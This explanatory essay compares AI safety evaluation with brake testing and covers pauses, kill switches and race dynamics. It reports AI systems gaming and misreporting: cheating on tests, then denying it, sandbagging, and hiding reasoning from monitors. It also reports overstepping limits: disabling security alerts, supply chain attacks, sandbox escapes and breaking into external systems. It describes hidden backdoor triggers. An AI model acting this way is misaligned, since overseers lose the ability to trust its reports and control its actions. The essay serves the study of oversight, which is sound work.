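Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to NTEA's *Light Vehicle Brake Systems*, a truck industry guide, but a regulator or a rival can buy the car and repeat the test. The required stopping distances also don't depend on how the brakes work. The Brake Report describes an American proposal that would let fully driverless vehicles omit the brake pedal but still require them to stop in the same distance.

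### Why so few stops are enough

Engineers understand the physics of friction, heat and wear, so they can work out how brakes will perform in conditions they haven't tested. Without that knowledge, one good stop in six would be poor evidence of reliability. They can also measure stopping distance in metres, which leaves little to argue about. The tests cover heavy and light loads, hot and cold brakes, and broken parts, and brakes don't behave differently because they are being tested.

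A machine can be built to detect when it is being tested, though. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

AI lacks the predictable physics that helps engineers test brakes. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that safety engineering has traditionally relied on a person who can take over, a machine that behaves predictably, known operating conditions and a complete specification written in advance. Their example is an automatic emergency brake, in which a system that has learned from data decides when to stop the car. The brake itself may be as predictable as ever, but lens flare can distort the camera's image, and a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection. The system also has to act faster than any person could take over,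 and nobody can list everything it will meet on the road.

A general-purpose language model is even harder to predict. No formula can calculate how it will behave in a new situation from how it behaved in earlier ones, and narrow training can change its answers on unrelated subjects, as happened in experiments on emergent misalignment.

The outcome is also harder to measure than a car's stopping distance, because a model can sometimes cheat on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each and found that all five cheated. Some looked up answers online, and some attacked systems unrelated to the task. When AISI asked them afterwards, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*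 (2026).

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. The company therefore relies on narrower tests and observations of real use, but says that how well either predicts behavior in unfamiliar situations is an open research question.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to a Chinese report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it does conclude that, it may not change its behavior. The 96% figure therefore shows how often the problem might arise, but not how much it distorts the results.

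Some evidence suggests a model's awareness of being tested can distort the results a lot. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described a quick experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task.

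A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make safety training look more effective than it is. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that reduced covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in its model o3. But the training also made models more likely to mention that they might be in a test. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, covert actions increased when researchers removed such remarks from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing that they were being tested.

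A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The gap seems to come from how the models interpreted the test. Those that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

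Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to check the cause. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. So testers can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The test was still somewhat useful, because models that did better in it also tended to do better in real work. A buyer could use it to help choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either would misbehave.

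Anthropic has measured how often awareness of being tested influences Mythos 5.2's choices, but not how it changes them. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, which readers would need to adjust the other scores.

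Dangerous-capability tests have the opposite weakness, since a model, unlike a car, might deliberately do badly in them. This is called sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could sandbag to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

### What testers found in Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." The people who ran the safety tests had already said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. One reason was that the model recognized about half of the tests. Another, Rodriguez explains, was that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

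That written reasoning, or chain of thought, is one of the main things testers use to understand why a model does something. In OpenAI's measurements, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra altered its chain of thought as instructed in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of its successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all.

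Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of whether it would stay within its instructions and worse on another. OpenAI built the first test after the break-in at Hugging Face, to see whether a model with a hard or impossible task would attack something other than its authorized target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks*. AISI ran the second, giving the models security work in a simulation and watching for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.

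Astra behaved much better than Sol in one test and much worse in the other. Both results could be accurate for the situations tested. OpenAI may have trained Astra against failures like the one at Hugging Face, and Astra may have detected that AISI's environment was simulated, which AISI called the main limitation of its results. Engineers would suspect faulty equipment if two test tracks ranked the same two cars in opposite orders by such margins.

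There are some arguments for OpenAI's decision. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this sort of activity, so it was testing the model's dispositions rather than the product customers would use. The release depended partly on the safeguards, as Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 had. Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks. But a model that reveals less of its reasoning may set off fewer warnings, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean Astra behaved better.

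OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, and sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix this.

### How many clean trials it takes

Without physics to rely on, testers have to count. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and testers run *n* independent trials. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, they need enough clean trials to make this probability 5% or less:

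(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. If a model in AISI's study of cheating had never cheated in its 475 runs, AISI could have concluded only that it cheated less than about once in 160 runs.

Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that an AI system fails less than once in 10,000 jobs. That many short conversations would be easy to run, but jobs that each keep an agent busy for a day would cost far more. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough, because a system that did ten million jobs a day would fail a thousand times a day. To show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million jobs, testers would need about three million clean trials.

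The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If testers make 100 slightly different versions of each of 300 scenarios, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, they learn about as much from the 30,000 trials as from 300 independent ones. If a rare trigger appears in none of the scenarios, running them more times will not reveal the failure it causes.

Evaluation awareness can make the calculation meaningless. If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, only the tests it fails to recognize provide evidence about its behavior in real use. The table shows what 30,000 clean trials would then establish with 95% confidence.

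| Tests the model recognizes | Informative trials | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 15,000 | Below 1 in 5,000 |
| 96% | 1,200 | Below 1 in 400 |
| All | 0 | Could be anything |

Testers don't know how often models recognize tests, because a model may recognize one without mentioning it. If they knew the rate, and it was below 100%, they could compensate by running more trials. The tests a model doesn't recognize may also be unrepresentative. They could be the easy ones, with little in them to prompt misbehavior.

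One way around this is to observe real use, as the researchers who caught Volkswagen did. OpenAI monitors its models while they do real work for its staff, and has found failures that way. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover security alerts and disabled them. But a company can't safely test for every danger this way, for example by giving an agent a real chance to shut down a power grid to see what it does.

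### Learning from failures that people survive

Brakes became reliable partly because people could learn from unreliable ones. Michael Dickens, who writes about the risks of AI, makes this point with the history of steam. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors spent decades fixing its faults. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, because no earlier steam machine had needed them. He is said to have driven it into a wall, but the next builder could add brakes.

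Dickens asks us to imagine designing that vehicle in 1765, never having heard of brakes, and knowing that any serious mistake would be fatal. He thinks the developers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be in this position. They may align a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then find that the same methods don't work on its successor. A little more time might let them fix the problem, but they won't get it if the successor can get through the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults and break out of the isolated environment in which they run it.

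Dickens's argument can hold even if alignment isn't very difficult, but it requires that nobody be able to recover from the first failure of the new kind. People have survived plenty of AI failures so far, and testers learn from them. AISI designed its test of Astra partly from earlier incidents. If AI grows stronger in small steps, and each new danger first appears in a mild form, developers may be able to keep learning as carmakers did. But AISI warns that finding failures of a kind no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question." The argument is therefore strongest for a large jump in capability, or for a model that hides its faults until it can act on them.

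Testing an AI can also endanger people outside the test, whereas a car with bad brakes can crash on an empty track without hurting anyone else. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

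### Safety cases

No single AI test is as convincing as measuring a car's stopping distance, but several imperfect pieces of evidence may be convincing together. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a good one, each claim has its own support, and a critic can see which claims the conclusion depends on. OpenAI plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The audits have already found models that used other people's credentials and fabricated records to replace lost ones.

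In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside groups to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
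- Strong tests don't bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

If a model can plan without leaving detectable traces, finding no attempts in tests or in internal use is much weaker evidence. That ability could undermine the support for several of the claims at once.

Unfortunately, models are getting better at this. In AISI's tests, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. AISI also tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused to try in 64% of runs.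 When it did try in the least protected sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and models still struggle to keep specified content out of very long chains of thought. A safety case could therefore be sound for uses where any harmful plan would need a lot of visible work, but it would have to be redone for each new model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and gives this as a reason oversight matters so much.

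Outside assessors also have less freedom than someone who buys a car and tests its brakes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Sam Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

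### Reading a model's internal activity

A mechanic can take off a wheel and measure the brake pads, which will show wear that a short drive might miss. Interpretability research aims to inspect AI models in a similar way, by working out what the activity inside them means. If this worked well enough, researchers could find problems in a model even if it behaved perfectly in a test.

Researchers at Anthropic have shown that this is partly possible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the lists of numbers inside the original model in English, and a second copy to try to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewarded both copies when the recovered numbers were close to the originals, so the description had to carry much of the same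 information.

They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason, without mentioning a test. But the descriptions of its internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method detected awareness of the test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

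These descriptions can be wrong, because the training rewards descriptions from which the numbers can be recovered, whether or not they are true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. A mechanic can check one gauge against another, but nobody has an independent list of a model's thoughts to compare the descriptions with.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how those parts produce behavior. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is the worry that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.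 Interpretability tools can help investigators find out why a model misbehaved and reveal thoughts that it didn't write down, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, and so can't certify a model as safe. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### Formal guarantees and their limits

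The most ambitious alternative to testing is proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets out a general approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is correct. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

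Rueß and Burton's emergency brake gives a simple picture of such a proof. Let *S* be the set of situations in which the car can still avoid a collision, and let *EB*(*S*) be the situations that can follow when the emergency brake acts in any of them. The proof would have to show that

*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*

A car that starts anywhere in the safe set stays in it. A proof of this covers every case, including those nobody would think to test, and it holds whether or not the system detects that it is being observed.

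Critics doubt that the world model and the specification can be good enough. For an emergency brake, the world model has to cover roads, weather and other drivers. For an AI system that gives medical advice or writes software, it would have to cover biology, computer networks and the way people respond to what they read. The specification would have to define harm without forbidding most useful actions. Producing the proof may be easier than getting the model and specification right. AI can now write very long computer-checked proofs of mathematical theorems, but the claim "this system will not seriously harm anyone" lacks the exact statement that a theorem has.

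Formal proof therefore looks more promising for safeguards than for models. Programmers can already prove that some small, critical programs meet their specifications. They might prove that a sandbox blocks every connection except those on a list, even if they couldn't prove anything useful about the model inside it. This would make the sandbox more like a certified brake, though a permitted connection could still carry a harmful message.

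Better engineering may solve some of these difficulties. Testers can make simulations more realistic, and researchers can improve their methods of reading a system's internal activity. World models for particular uses, such as running a chemical plant, may become accurate enough to rely on. No known mathematical result rules out very strong evidence that a particular system is safe for a particular job.

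Other limits will remain however good the tools become. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Regulators therefore can't hope for a checker that gives the right answer about every system a company might submit. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or building only programs that come with a proof.

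Testing a model from the outside can miss a hidden trigger. A model might misbehave only when it receives a secret code of 128 binary digits. Even if testers had tried a trillion codes every second since the beginning of the universe, they would have covered only about a billionth of the possibilities. Testers would learn almost nothing about the trigger from a trillion good answers, though someone who could read the model's internal workings might find it. Instead of a code, a model might also wait for a real opportunity that testers can't convincingly imitate.

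Even a perfect proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate, and no proof can establish that accuracy. Brake tests have the same limitation. FMVSS 135 specifies a dry road with good grip, and a car that passes every test can still slide through a junction on ice. But drivers know about ice, and engineers can calculate how much further the car will slide.

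## Whether anyone can stop AI development in time

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that the AI industry can slow down as a driver who expects ice can. "All I have is a gas pedal. I don't have a brake pedal," he told CNN in June 2026 (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). The brake he lacks is capability restraint, the power to halt development, rather than a filter or a better-behaved model.

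Clark was discussing *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay written with a colleague, Marina Favaro. The essay warns that AI systems may become able to design their own successors, which would speed up progress and make it harder to supervise. As evidence, it describes 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models that saw only the work up to that point suggested a next step, and another model judged whether it was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time, according to the judging model. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time, so the models were not yet better researchers overall.

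The essay asks only for the option of a global freeze, although CNN's headline said that Anthropic wanted the freeze itself. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. MyJoyOnline's *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder* notes that Clark did not explain to the BBC how anyone could build the brake pedal. While asking for a way to slow AI development, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public to raise money for more powerful AI.

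### Why the power to stop matters

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a fuller case for "building the brakes." He wants people to be able to restrain AI development if the evidence shows they need to. He thinks safety depends on making more capable AI safe to build (safety progress), judging how dangerous the next step is (risk evaluation), and not taking that step too soon (capability restraint).

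In Carlsmith's model, development is safe only while the capability frontier (the level reached so far) stays within the safety range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation measures the gap between the two, and capability restraint holds back the frontier.

Suppose the safety range extends to 100 on some scale of capability and rises by 4 a month, while the frontier is at 80 and rises by 6. The gap of 20 closes by 2 a month, so the frontier passes the range after 10 months, at a capability of 140. Now suppose a breakthrough immediately raises the range to 120. The frontier then passes it after 20 months, at 200. The breakthrough lets AI advance further safely, as in the brakes analogy. But if nobody can slow the frontier, it still leaves the safety range, and AI is more powerful when that happens.

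If developers can stop, they can use the extra 60 points and then hold the frontier to the 4 points a month that safety research can support. The enabling claim therefore depends on the power to stop whenever capability may outrun safety. If the range rose by 7 points a month instead of 4, the frontier would never catch up with it, and nobody would need to hold the frontier back.

Stopping late has drawbacks even in this simple example. If developers take three months to notice that they have left the safe range and stop, the frontier ends up 6 points beyond it. They then have to wait another month and a half for safety research, which advances 4 points a month, to catch up.

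That calculation assumes that safety research continues at full speed during a halt. *Against racing to AGI* describes the opposing view, that researchers need stronger models to study and to help with the work. If the range rose by only 1 point a month during the halt, catching up would take six months. Under a ban on all AI research, the range might hardly rise. Carlsmith therefore wants any system of restraint to let alignment research continue and to include a way of approving the next step once it is safe.

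### How long to hold the brake

Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Carlsmith calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.

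How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how high it is. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that for people alive today a delay of more than a few years would generally be too long, even if the initial risk were 99%. Suppose a year of research cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, and each later year cuts the remaining risk by a quarter. If a year of waiting is worthwhile only when it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, waiting stops being worthwhile after about seven years, with a risk of about 2.7% remaining. Someone who insisted on a proof of safety would wait much longer. Carlsmith favors several years of restraint, and perhaps many more, but criticizes advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% without asking how quickly research was reducing it.

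### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026, so at least one company has a brake of its own.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | A service it used for training, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models for release | Its agents had compromised its research systems and broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | It wanted more evidence of alignment, and the new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
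| After 20 September, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model deceived users and exceeded its instructions more than its predecessor had |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research." The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also did not restart everything at once. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before the October restart, the company cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found.

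Cancelling the release was a stronger test of OpenAI's restraint, because the company gave up a finished product. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision and noted that it came less than a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Altman called it part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that customers wanted. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base, so it rejected one version but did not stop at that level of capability.

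In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's new requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward." This is the same argument as the brakes analogy, and OpenAI had already given something up for its safety measures by then.

But the pauses were short and covered only part of OpenAI's work. When OpenAI restricted some of its training in the summer, its computing power "moved rather than stopped," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Competitors didn't have to join in. Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping." Clark's remark is therefore too strong as a claim about a single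 company but fair about the industry.

### Thirty-five seconds and thirty hours

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a faster brake that can cut off a research job's access to AI models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is a safeguard around running models, whereas the pauses restrained the development of AI capabilities.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room stops a research job. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by cancelling the permission. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores Control Room's recent answers instead of checking every time. If Control Room fails, every request is refused, much as a heavy truck's spring brakes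 come on when it loses air pressure.

Control Room has the advantage of not needing the model's cooperation, but the model must be running on OpenAI's systems, so it could not stop a stolen copy. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of a job may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a program that an agent had already started might continue. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures for false alarms.

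The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the order, so in the stopping-distance formula they count as braking time, not reaction time. The July incident shows how long the reaction can take. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the actual incident, nobody stopped the agents during that time.

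Thirty hours is about 3,000 times as long as 35 seconds. In a car whose brakes took 3 seconds to stop it, this would be like the driver taking more than two and a half hours to press the pedal. Control Room would have made no difference in July without better monitoring to alert someone to use it.

| Case | Time to raise an alert | Time from alert to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July incident | No alert in time | No stop in time | More than 30 hours before the breach |
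| July incident, replayed with new monitoring | About 30 minutes | Not part of the replay | Unknown |
| September incident | Up to 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours | Up to about 2 hours 45 minutes |
| OpenAI's targets, with Control Room | 30 minutes | 30 minutes for a decision, plus 35 seconds | About 1 hour |

In September a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic stop had failed, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Control Room should shorten that kind of delay. Under OpenAI's current rules, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, the 35 seconds make up only about 1% of the total time, so reducing them to zero, as OpenAI plans, would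 hardly help.

A stop that took an hour to take effect would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face. Agents working 30 times as fast would have arrived at about the moment the stop took effect. Monitoring might also miss the problem. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

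### An AI system that wants to stop

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes making shutdown an AI system's main goal. Conitzer starts from computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A very capable system might disable its off switch before anyone realized how capable it was.

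Conitzer would give the system the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of being useful. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes. The designers would make the inner one deliberately weak, so that any system with dangerous abilities could escape it and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. They would make the outer one as strong as possible. A system too weak to reach the button would pursue its secondary goal and do useful work, while a dangerously strong one would press the button. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

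For example, if the designers were worried about a system gaining unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down when it visits, and tell the system the address. Web access would then give the system a quick way to achieve its main goal of being shut down, so it would look for this tripwire rather than try to avoid it, as other systems might.

The proposal depends on giving the system exactly the right goal, which is an alignment problem. A system might put off shutting down until it had finished its other work, or do great damage to prevent anyone from switching it back on. Training might also produce a system that only appeared to want to shut down, and evaluation awareness would make this hard to check. The brake could therefore fail because of misalignment, the problem it was meant to guard against. A designer could still add it to safeguards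 that don't rely on the system's goals, though Conitzer doesn't think anyone can prove in general that adding it would do no harm.

People might also defeat the safety valve, as a steam engine's operator can by tying it shut to get more power. If a valuable system kept shutting itself down, its owners would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it. Conitzer worries about an arms race in which developers do this repeatedly.

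### What the other drivers do

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes the problem in its title. Anthropic concedes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but expects this would change little besides who is in front. Clark calls slowing down a "collective action problem" in an NPR interview, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026).

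*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analyzed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

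Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Many participants chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%.

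The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

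The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The players also bore all the risk themselves, unlike AI developers, who may have even less reason to be careful. But if companies copy each other, as these players did, one company's visible restraint could make another company more likely to show restraint.

### Whether racing pays

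People who argue for racing usually treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* rejects this view but illustrates it with two countries that each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The safety-performance tradeoff after a safety breakthrough has the same structure.

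Carlsmith thinks the danger of extinction may change the payoffs in the game. In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into payoffs, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world its rival leads at 0.4, a world they share at 0.7, and a world it leads at 1. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

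| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Now the country does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for hares if they expect the others to give up on the stag. Each country has to believe that the other will hold back, but they don't need an agreement that forces them to act against their interests. If one country assumes that the other will race, it will race too, so the assumption can cause the race.

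The result depends on how dangerous the country thinks AI is. If it put the chance of extinction at 5% when anyone rushed and 1% when nobody did, it would value rushing alone at 0.95 and holding back together at only 0.69. It would also do better by rushing if its rival rushed, so the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who agrees with Sacks that there is no evidence for an uncontrollable superintelligence will see little reason to hold back, whatever anyone else does. Better evidence about the danger might therefore help make restraint possible as much as a treaty would.

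### How rivals could slow down together

Anthropic says a credible pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Clark points out that hostile countries stabilized parts of the nuclear arms race during the Cold War. But Anthropic acknowledges that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that arms control took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race can't slow down.

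Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because leading AI systems need huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to monitor and control. Carlsmith thinks governments should demand safety cases for AI at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and is more optimistic about such rules within one country than about international ones, but still fairly pessimistic overall. International restraint is harder, and it could concentrate power over AI in very few hands or let authoritarian governments catch up. A long pause could also let unused computing power and ideas build up, so that AI advanced abruptly when the pause ended.

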